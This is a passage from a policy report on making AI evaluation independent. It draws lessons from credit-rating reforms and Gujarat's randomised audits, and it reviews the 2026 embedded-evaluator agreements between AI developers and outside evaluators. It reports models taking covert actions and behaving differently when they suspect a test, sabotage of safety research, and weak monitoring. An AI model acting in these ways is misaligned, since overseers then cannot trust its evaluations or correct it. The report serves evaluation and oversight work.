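| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Taking one passage from each of 300 transcripts would avoid this problem, at the cost of learning the context of 300 different runs.

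### Are any records missing?

A random sample can't reveal runs that the developer left off the list. To look for those, the evaluator needs to start from a second source and check whether its entries appear in the main records, as METR's staff did when they traced messages back to transcripts. Checking in the other direction, from transcripts to messages, would show that the transcripts are real but not that the set is complete.

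Other second sources could include computing bills, security alerts, or the logs of an outside company that the agents contacted. If the evaluator picks 300 random entries from one of these sources and finds them all in the main records, it is likely that at most about 1% of that source's entries are missing from those records. This check can't detect activity that is missing from both sources. It also provides weaker evidence when the developer holds both, because a single faulty export or decision to delete data could affect both.

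Evaluators can't do any of this through an ordinary API. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only the user-facing interface and have no control over internal logging.

### Repeating part of the work

An evaluator can also recalculate a developer's result from the original transcripts, which takes fairly little work and can reveal successes that were really cheating. A more thorough check is re-performance, in which the evaluator runs the tasks again. Using a different harness for the new run guards against a result that depends on the developer's setup. This precaution matters most on long tasks.

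The evaluator should rerun a large enough random sample of tasks. If a developer reports 60% success on a large set and the evaluator reruns 50 of the tasks, chance alone could move the evaluator's result by about 14 percentage points in either direction. With 400 tasks, the margin is about 5 points. A small rerun can therefore reveal a large error in the reported figure but can't reliably detect a small one.

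Summaries can be repeated too, by giving the same records to another developer's model. The overlap between the two sets of findings gives a rough estimate of what both models missed. Suppose Sol flags 60 transcripts, the second model flags 50, and people confirm that all of these contain misconduct. If 40 transcripts are on both lists, the second model found two thirds of Sol's cases. If it also found two thirds of all cases, the total is

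$$\frac{60\times 50}{40}=75.$$

The two models found 70 different cases between them, so there are probably about five more that neither found. This estimate assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If the same well-written excuses mislead both models, they will miss the same cases, and the true total will be higher than 75.

### Planting known cases

The most direct way to find out what a summariser misses is to test it on transcripts that the evaluator already knows contain misconduct. The evaluator could take ordinary transcripts, insert misconduct into 40 of them, mix these with the real records, and count how many of the 40 the summariser reports. The evaluator should also include transcripts it knows to be clean, since a summariser that flagged everything would find all 40.

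If the summariser finds 34 of the 40, its detection rate is 85%. With $\hat p=0.85$, $n=40$ and $z=1.96$, a standard formula called the Wilson interval gives the 95% range:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

or roughly 71% to 93%. Finding 340 of 400 would narrow this to between 81% and 88%. Canada's innovation department recommends reporting such ranges with almost all evaluation results in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, and also recommends that people spot-check the work of models used as judges.

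A detection rate lets the evaluator estimate how many real cases it has missed. Sol's detection rate for faked commands in that investigation is unknown, but if it was 85%, the 96 transcripts it found would imply about 113 in total. If it was 71%, the total would be about 135.

Planted cases can make a summariser look better than it is if they are easier to spot than real ones. Suppose half of the real cases are obvious and half are well hidden, and the summariser catches 95% of the obvious ones but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its real detection rate is 65%, but an evaluator that plants only obvious cases will measure about 95%. Copying episodes from past incidents would help, although the incidents investigators know about tend to be the ones that were easier to find.

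The summariser might also recognise the test and work more carefully. The evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test comes from models under evaluation, not models writing summaries. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13.2% of the time, rising to 24.2% when researchers removed its reasoning about being evaluated. Reading the summariser's reasoning would reveal only some of its test awareness. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, researchers found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%. Auditors have a similar problem, since employees may count stock more carefully when an auditor is watching.

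### Costs and cooperation

The $400,000 of free credit in the Hugging Face investigation gives a rough idea of computing costs. If the twelve sweeps had used all of it, each would have cost about $33,000, or about $25 per transcript. At that rate, adding 40 planted transcripts to one sweep would cost about $1,000, and repeating the sweep with a second, similarly priced model would cost about $33,000. For planted cases, people's time would probably be the larger expense, because someone has to write misconduct that is hard to distinguish from the real thing.

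| Check | Main cost | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the tested and released models | Repeating private prompts after release | A list of permitted settings. Special hardware for stronger proof |
| Draw a random sample | Reading time | A complete numbered list and the chosen records |
| Test completeness | Tracing entries between sources | A second source, unless an outsider holds one |
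| Rerun tasks in another harness | Tokens and often a week or more of work | Access to the model, if it is not yet public |
| Use another developer's model | Computing | Permission to process confidential records with it |
| Plant known cases | Writing realistic cases | A way to add records to those the summariser reads |

Without special cooperation, an evaluator can run only the first and fourth checks, and only after the model is public. An evaluator with a few days inside a developer should probably begin with planted cases and a small random sample. Both take fairly little effort and show how far the evaluator can trust the summaries it will use for everything else.

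Planted cases are even more useful when the evaluator can't see the original records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. An evaluator could not compare those summaries with the originals, but it could plant records it had written that contain misconduct and measure how often the summariser missed it.

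A developer determined to deceive could defeat several of these checks, for example by leaving runs out of both the list and the second source. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits, and auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. As of January 2026, they considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

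## Which safeguards does the financial record support?

After the 2008 crisis, lawmakers and regulators tried to make rating agencies less dependent on the firms whose securities they rated. Some reforms gave agencies and investors more information about the loans. Others concerned who chose the agency, who paid it, or what it stood to lose from an inaccurate rating. The strongest evidence for any of these ideas comes from factory audits in India, where researchers could assign auditors at random and have the pollution measured again.

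### Publishing what loan reviewers find

Before the crisis, Clayton and similar firms compared loan tapes with the paper files, but their reports went to the arrangers. In August 2008 NCRC (2008), an association of more than 600 American community groups, asked the SEC to require disclosure of the results of any such checks. Two rules that the SEC put into effect in June 2015 require much of this disclosure.

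The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) explains that, under Rule 15Ga-2, an issuer or underwriter that obtains an outside due-diligence report on a rated deal must file the report's findings and conclusions in a public database. Under Rule 17g-10, the reviewing firm must provide a certificate that describes what it examined and how, summarises what it found, and attests that its review was thorough. A rating agency that receives this certificate must publish it with the rating.

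Had these rules existed in 2006, investors could have learned the results of Clayton's reviews. But the rules apply only when someone commissions a review, and an arranger that expects bad results can order a narrower review or none. There seems to be no study isolating the rules' effect on ratings, so the main argument for them is that they close an obvious gap.

Publishing data on every loan has better support. From January 2013, the European Central Bank required banks that wanted to borrow against their securitised loans to report the details of each loan in a standard format. Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2017), in *Enhancing Loan Quality Through Transparency*, found that loans made under this rule defaulted less often and lost less money when they did default. Europe's economic recovery could explain part of the improvement, but it would not so easily explain why the improvement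 was greater at banks that collected more loan-level data.

The European study measured loan quality rather than rating quality, and it can't rule out the accurate but misleading tapes that Rajan and his colleagues described. Coverage is also incomplete, because the SEC has required loan-level data for several kinds of publicly offered securities since November 2016, but not for private placements.

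A more general objection is that disclosure helps only if somebody uses it. In *Credit Rating Agencies and the Credit Crisis*, Darcy argued in 2009 that disclosure rules would not stop rating agencies from compromising their ratings. Investors had not understood the products or questioned the ratings, and regulations that relied on ratings gave them a reason to buy anyway. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010, addressed those regulations by requiring federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but it could not make investors read the files.

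### Giving a second agency the same data

Rule 17g-5 is meant to give the information behind a rating to other readers with the skills to assess it. Since June 2010, an agency hired to rate a structured product in the United States has had to list the deal on a website that other registered agencies can use. The arranger must post everything it gives the hired agency, at the same time, so that a competitor can publish its own rating without being hired. An arranger that pushed for an inflated rating would then risk a lower one from an agency it was not paying.

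The rule is cheap. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* estimated in 2024 that it applied to about 1,480 new deals a year and cost the industry $14.1 million. That is about $9,500 per new deal, though most of the money goes to updating information about older deals.

Few agencies seem to have used the rule. In 2018 two industry groups told the SEC that very few agencies had asked for access to the arrangers' websites, and called the rule ineffective. The groups' members had to maintain the websites, so they had a reason to complain, but they were also well placed to know who had asked. The SEC did not dispute the point, and in 2019 it told its staff to evaluate the rule further.

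The low use is unsurprising, because an agency that publishes an uninvited rating does the same work as the hired agency for no fee, and may annoy an arranger that could hire it next time. Criticising a competitor's rating costs less than producing a full one, and *SEC Issues Annual Staff Reports on Credit Rating Agencies* notes that some agencies had begun to publish uninvited commentary of this kind. If AI developers had to give a second evaluator the same records as the first, somebody would probably have to pay the second evaluator to read them.

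The rule may still have done some good among agencies competing for the work. A Fitch executive said that "rating agency information arbitrage has been eliminated", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Securitization Players Endorse Unsolicited Rating Requirement, Differ on Specifics* (2013). An arranger could no longer get a better rating by telling one agency less than another, but it could still choose between them. The smaller agency Morningstar complained in Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Rule Ineffective Against Rating Shopping, CRAs Standing Firm on Rating Methodologies* that ratings shopping was "alive and well", although it thought agencies had not yet lowered their standards. Morningstar wanted a larger share of the business, but its complaint is consistent with how the rule works.

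### Compulsory second ratings and rotation

A 2013 European Union regulation limits the issuer's choice more directly. It requires an issuer that wants a rating for a structured product to hire at least two agencies independent of each other.

This should reduce the bias from shopping, by an amount that depends on how many agencies are available. In the earlier example, agencies are right on average, with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the issuer sees every opinion and publishes only the most favourable ones it is allowed to, the published ratings err in its favour by the amounts in the table.

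| Agencies the issuer consults | It must publish one rating | It must publish two: their average | It must publish two: the lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $0.85\,\sigma$ | $0.42\,\sigma$ | $0$ |
| 6 | $1.27\,\sigma$ | $0.95\,\sigma$ | $0.64\,\sigma$ |

With three agencies, an investor can remove the bias by trusting the lower of the two ratings, because it is the middle opinion of the three. But six agencies were registered to rate asset-backed securities in the United States in 2024, and with six, even the lower rating is too favorable. The same EU regulation asks issuers to consider hiring a small agency, which may be good for competition but gives issuers more opinions to choose from. Nobody seems to have measured the rule's effect on the accuracy of ratings.

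The regulation also introduced rotation, but only for re-securitisations, which are structured products built from other structured products. An issuer generally had to change agencies after four years. In theory, an agency will be more careful if it expects a successor to look at the same borrower, and it has less to gain from pleasing a client it must soon leave. But the departing agency takes its knowledge with it, and its replacement also wants to please the client. There is little evidence on whether the rule worked, because few of these products were on sale after the crisis and the EU has banned most new ones since 2019.

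### Taking the choice away from the issuer

Congress considered a more radical safeguard, which was to have a public or private body assign a rating agency to each structured product. Section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, which grew out of a proposal by Senator Al Franken, told the SEC to study the idea. Any resulting system would prevent issuers and underwriters from choosing the agency that made the first rating (U.S. Code, 2010). The SEC was to use the version the Senate had passed unless it determined that an alternative would better serve investors and the public.

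The SEC asked for comments in 2011 and published its staff's report in December 2012. Orrick, a law firm, says the report set out three options: an assignment system, changes to Rule 17g-5, or other ways of paying agencies. The report recommended a roundtable as the next step. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before the SEC decided. The SEC has not adopted an assignment system, although *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* shows that the section was still in the law in April 2026.

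There are two reasonable objections to assignment. Investors might treat an agency chosen by a public body as officially approved and do even less checking themselves, a danger Congress told the SEC to consider. Also, an agency that gets its share of the work however well it performs has little reason to do the work well. No one has tested either objection in finance, but researchers in India have tested a system designed to address the second.

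### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Gujarat already had a form of auditor rotation, but it had not produced audits that anyone trusted. Nobody could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile mill cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

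All 473 eligible factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile mills, entered the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left 240 in the old one for the 2009 and 2010 audits.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

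A 20% chance that any given reading will be repeated adds up quickly for an auditor who cheats often. An auditor who falsifies one reading has an 80% chance of escaping a repeat, but one who falsifies ten has only about an 11% chance of escaping a repeat altogether.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories in the old system. Auditors there reported that 93% of factories met the limit for dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors strongly tended to report readings just under the limit, presumably because those showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

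| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants: auditors' figure minus the colleges' | 29 points | 5 points |
| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many dust readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the reformed rules, so better auditors joining the reformed system can't explain the change.

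About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Gujarat's regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

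The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers had not randomised their timing. They also argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would keep a reputation that attracts clients, even with repeat visits.

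Roughly 30% of factories submitted no audit report in a given year under either system, so the reform did not solve the problem of missing records. The most polluting factories may have been especially likely to skip the report under the old rules, but adjusting for this left the main results largely unchanged. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

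Gujarat's regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in 2015, after the state's High Court agreed. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that now assigns auditors at random across the state. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the repeat visits were still missing four years later, and that officials were reading the audit reports instead. A lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may have prevented the visits. The statewide system therefore lacks the part that caught false readings, and the experiment does not show how well the system works without it. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme but changed nothing.

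Pollution is also easier to check than a credit rating. Two people with the same instrument can measure the same chimney ten days apart, while a AAA rating may take years to prove wrong, and a security that deserved the rating can still default through bad luck. In AI evaluation, a score on a fixed set of tasks is more like a chimney reading, because a second evaluator can run the tasks again, while a conclusion that risk is "very low" is more like a rating. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms available in the first year. When evaluators are few and each needs months to understand a company, yearly random assignment would waste much of what they learn. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

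### Changing who pays

Under a milder reform, issuers still paid the rating agencies, but at a different time. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge for their initial work whether or not the issuer then chose them. This is close to the advance fee in Bolton and his co-authors' model, but the issuer still decides which agency to hire next time.

Investors could pay for ratings instead of issuers, as they did until the 1970s. The two largest agencies began charging issuers at different times, Moody's in 1970 and S&P in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the ratings the two gave to the same corporate bonds. While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match, but only for bonds where it had more reason to please the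 issuer, because the expected fees were higher or the credit quality was lower. That pattern is hard to explain without a conflict of interest, although higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate.

Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, studied companies that S&P already rated when Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, began to cover them. S&P's ratings of those companies became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes gave investors more information. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so they may have differed in other ways from the companies it didn't cover. Still, the effect was the opposite of what happened when Fitch, an agency paid by issuers, gained market share. A second opinion seems to help more when someone other than the seller pays for it.

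Investor-paid agencies have their own problems. Subscribers can share ratings with others, so too few people may pay for them. Investors also have a stake in the ratings. A fund that already owns a bond does not want it downgraded, and one whose rules require highly rated assets may welcome a generous rating on a high-yielding bond. Both studies also concern ordinary corporate bonds, which outsiders can analyse from public accounts. An investor-paid agency rating a mortgage pool would still have needed the arranger's loan tape.

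### Making agencies liable

The Dodd-Frank Act also made it easier to sue rating agencies and gave the SEC more power to punish them, on the theory that agencies would make fewer mistakes if they were penalized for them.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found no evidence that corporate bond ratings became more accurate after the law passed. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings about companies that did not default, and their downgrades were less informative. These effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and the two larger agencies had more reputation to protect.

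A small calculation shows how liability can have this effect. Suppose a missed default costs an agency \$4 million and a false warning costs it \$1 million. The agency loses least on average by warning investors whenever the chance of default is above 20%. If new liability raises the cost of a missed default to \$19 million, the threshold falls to 5%. The agency then issues many more warnings without knowing any more about the companies.

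The study compares ratings before and after a law that applied to every agency at once, which makes it harder to rule out other causes, although the researchers checked for the effects of the business cycle. It leaves out structured products, where ratings had been too generous and more caution might have been welcome. The law also caused a problem for those products by exposing agencies to liability as experts if an issuer quoted their ratings in certain offering documents. In July 2010 the agencies refused to allow this, and the SEC's staff then let issuers leave the ratings out so that sales of asset-backed securities could continue.

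Darcy preferred penalties tied to the quality of an agency's ratings. Gujarat's accuracy pay for auditors worked somewhat like this. It avoided the bias towards caution because auditors lost money whether they reported too much pollution or too little. But this approach needs a quick and reliable measure of the truth, which rating agencies rarely have.

### Has checking improved since 2008?

Tricolor, a Texas company that sold used cars and lent to buyers with poor credit, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. JPMorgan Chase, one of its lenders, wrote off $170 million. In December 2025 federal prosecutors charged Tricolor's founder and its chief operating officer with fraud. They alleged that the company had pledged the same car loans to more than one lender and had altered records to make worthless loans look acceptable. Two other former executives had pleaded guilty and were cooperating,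 so part of the account rests on their admissions as well as on the prosecutors' allegations.

If the allegations are right, the case shows a weakness in the usual way of checking loans. Two banks might each lend against 10,000 car loans, with 2,000 loans on both lists. If each bank checks 100 loans against the paper files, neither will find anything wrong, because every double-pledged loan has a real borrower, car and file. Even if the banks compare their samples, there is an 82% chance that no loan appears in both. But if one bank compares its 100 loans with the other's complete list, it should find about 20 matches.

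This reverses the completeness test, because the bank needs to learn whether records it already has also appear somewhere else. The bank can't learn this from its own files, however carefully it checks them. Lenders have good commercial reasons not to show competitors their lists, so a neutral registry would probably have to do the matching.

The Tricolor case offers limited evidence about the rating reforms because much of the alleged double-pledging involved bank credit lines, while the rules on published due diligence apply to securities. It does show that lenders could rely on a borrower's data for years even when they had their own money at stake and the staff to check it.

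Evidence about private ratings is also discouraging. An agency shows these ratings only to the issuer and selected investors, and American life insurers have increasingly used them to work out how much capital they must hold. When staff of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' body, assessed a set of privately rated securities, the private ratings were on average more than two notches higher than the staff's own. The staff may have been too harsh, and only later defaults can show whether they were. But we would expect a gap in this direction if issuers were shopping for ratings, and outsiders can do little to investigate because the ratings are private.

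### Ranking the safeguards

The table ranks the safeguards by the quality of the evidence for them, not by how well they would work. Published due-diligence findings, for example, may be very valuable, but nobody has measured their effect. Legal liability has its own row because researchers have studied it with some care and the result was unfavourable.

| Evidence | Safeguard | Main reservation |
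|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Random assignment, a fixed fee from a central fund, repeat checks and accuracy pay, all together | It concerned pollution, which is easy to measure again |
| Natural comparison, favourable | An additional rater paid by investors | Tested on corporate bonds, where much of the data is public |
| Natural comparison, favourable | Standard data on every loan | Improved the loans, with no direct evidence about ratings |
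| Natural comparison, unfavourable | Greater legal liability | More false warnings and no gain in accuracy |
| Plausible but untested | Published due-diligence findings | Nobody has to commission a review |
| Plausible but untested | Two compulsory ratings | Weaker when the issuer has many agencies to choose from |
| Plausible but untested | Assignment by a neutral body, without repeat checks | An assigned agency may make little effort |
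| Plausible but untested | Fees owed whether or not the issuer picks the agency | The issuer still controls future work |
| Tried with little visible effect | Equal data access for agencies that were not hired | Nobody pays them to use it |
| Tried with little visible effect | Rotation | Hardly applied in the EU, and audits in Gujarat were unreliable despite it |

The Gujarat package is also the only one of these safeguards that routinely gave the checkers their own evidence, because engineering colleges went to the factories and took new samples. Most of the financial reforms changed who received the arranger's data or who was paid to interpret it.

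## Do today's AI evaluation agreements and rules contain these safeguards?

By December 2026 no AI developer had publicly accepted anything like the full Gujarat system. Developers still choose their own evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of an evaluator's work. Under recent agreements, some evaluators can now publish without the developer's approval, and some can tell readers what they asked to see but were not shown.

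### What evaluators have asked for

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies backed the idea of embedded evaluators, whose staff would work inside the developer with nearly the same access as employees. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations then signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which sets five conditions for this work.

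The signatories want evaluators to be independent. No frontier company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or tie their pay to their findings. Each company should give access to several organisations with different expertise, and let them state any disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company could remove material only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security or customers' privacy.

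The other two conditions concern retaliation and access. The signatories want protection against lawsuits, and funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. They also want the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from the letter's conditions, but the conditions correspond fairly well to the problems in earlier cases. Funding that continues after a harsh report, for example, would serve part of the purpose of Gujarat's central fund. Unlike the Gujarat system, the letter doesn't call for a neutral body to choose the evaluator or for anyone to repeat a sample of the evaluator's work. It also allows the developer to pay the evaluator a flat fee, so the evaluator still has a reason to want to be hired again.

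The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's own standard for evaluation terms, as an example of how to make such conditions routine. METR, SecureBio and the nonprofit research lab Transluce were early adopters. A common standard makes evaluators' terms easier to compare, but a developer can still decline to work with any evaluator who insists on it.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Otherwise, the company encourages employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

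Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest, Anthropic decides what an evaluator needs for one narrow study, and the evaluator must get approval to publish. In the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still make it remove information in categories agreed beforehand, but the evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. In the top tier, which so far includes only METR, the evaluator gets employee-like access under similar publication terms.

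These terms are clearly better than the veto in METR's earlier reviews, but Anthropic still has the final say on whether a fact belongs to one of the agreed categories. If the company stretched a category to cover something embarrassing, METR could object in public but could not reveal the withheld fact.

It is too early to know how the narrower categories will work, but METR's November assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic shows what outsiders lose when the company can redact any non-public information. Redaction removed most of the assessment's best evidence. METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. The chair of a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the company about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report,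 and accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

Even so, private access can change what an evaluator concludes. In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with misaligned models. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. The private version of the report contained examples of worrying behaviour and showed how Anthropic's monitoring responded. After reading it, METR thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied, and that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

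METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but the consulting firm Accenture does. Anthropic believes the government or a fund with several contributors should eventually pay evaluators, but neither source of funding exists yet, so it pays Accenture directly. Anthropic and Accenture also expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, so Accenture has more at stake in the relationship than a single fee.

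### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The agreements give evaluators narrower access than Altman's promise suggested.

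Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for its work with OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will see selected tests, many transcripts and the raw reasoning of a few models. OpenAI will decide whether to give them more, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The Hugging Face report did not include such a list, which would have been useful to its readers.

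Transluce controls the text of its report, and OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. Under the agreement, Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap, given the risks from internal use that Apollo Research has warned about. An unredacted version of the report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on findings that the public will not see.

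Apollo Research's pilot is longer, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the systems that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The assessment tests four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these systems.
- Strong tests and attempted attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
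- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about it, someone would be able to detect that reasoning.

Testing stated claims partly answers Cotra's complaint that companies seldom say anything about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. The claim about internal use is the easiest to refute, since one clear attempt would disprove it. Confirming it would require nearly complete records, and even then the evaluator might miss a well-hidden attempt. The claim about incentives is harder to confirm or refute, because a training process may reward subversion only in situations that nobody has tested.

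METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within the run and sample its checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. The scope is narrow, but this is a better starting point than the first Hugging Face transcripts, which OpenAI had picked itself. Choosing the largest run also leaves OpenAI less room to pick one that happened to go well.

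Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, who plan to use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and reports that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. The work may be valuable, but it is closer to technical help than to an outside evaluation.

### How far short do the pilots fall?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might see a problem before anyone writes a report about it.

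If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so under these terms an employee could not privately raise a complaint about the company with Apollo. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

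Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Requiring a second source is reasonable, and financial auditors need one too. But when the only other evidence is inside OpenAI, the company can keep a true statement out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know whether the missing information was important.

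Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because they are voluntary, but argues that they do not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has said that the pilots fulfil its commitments under the White House accord, which may be true, because those commitments were weaker than Altman's pledge.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
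|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | Anthropic pays no fee, but has supplied tokens | OpenAI pays no fee, but covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| Who supplies the harness and data? | Anthropic supplies internal tools, systems and data | OpenAI supplies models and data. Transluce can add some of its own tools and tests | OpenAI supplies models, data, tools and computing, and Apollo runs its own tests |
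| Can the evaluator see raw records? | Broadly, outside the excluded categories | Many transcripts, and raw reasoning | Training data and flagged behaviour. Full transcripts unclear |
| Who can redact or veto? | Anthropic can redact agreed categories. No veto | OpenAI can ask for redactions. No results on internal-only models | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
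| Must the evaluator disclose its reliance? | No known duty, but METR may describe its access | Transluce has promised to | No known duty, but Apollo may describe its conditions and limits |

### What laws and pledges require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an outside evaluation. A developer that signs the code agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its riskiest models. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The developer must also tell the EU's AI Office what access it gave the evaluators. The office could then learn about a weak evaluation that the public cannot see, but the developer still chooses the evaluators.

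California's frontier AI law of 2025 does not require outside evaluations. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties, and they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. They may redact trade secrets and security information from these documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. A developer could comply by accurately reporting an outside evaluator's involvement without mentioning that the evaluator worked from a summary. New York's law is much the same.

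Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Six companies later promised to hire auditors but gave few details about what the auditors will see. Hiring an accounting firm to read policies would presumably fulfill that promise, as would hiring a team to search transcripts.

| Question | AI Evaluator Forum's letter | EU code | California's 2025 law | White House accord |
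|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer, from independent organisations | The developer | The developer, if it uses one | The developer |
| Who pays? | Open, but payment must not depend on findings | Not specified | Not specified | The developer, if it hires an auditor |
| Who supplies the harness and data? | The developer gives access to the tools and data its senior staff use | The developer gives "appropriate" access | Not specified | Unclear |
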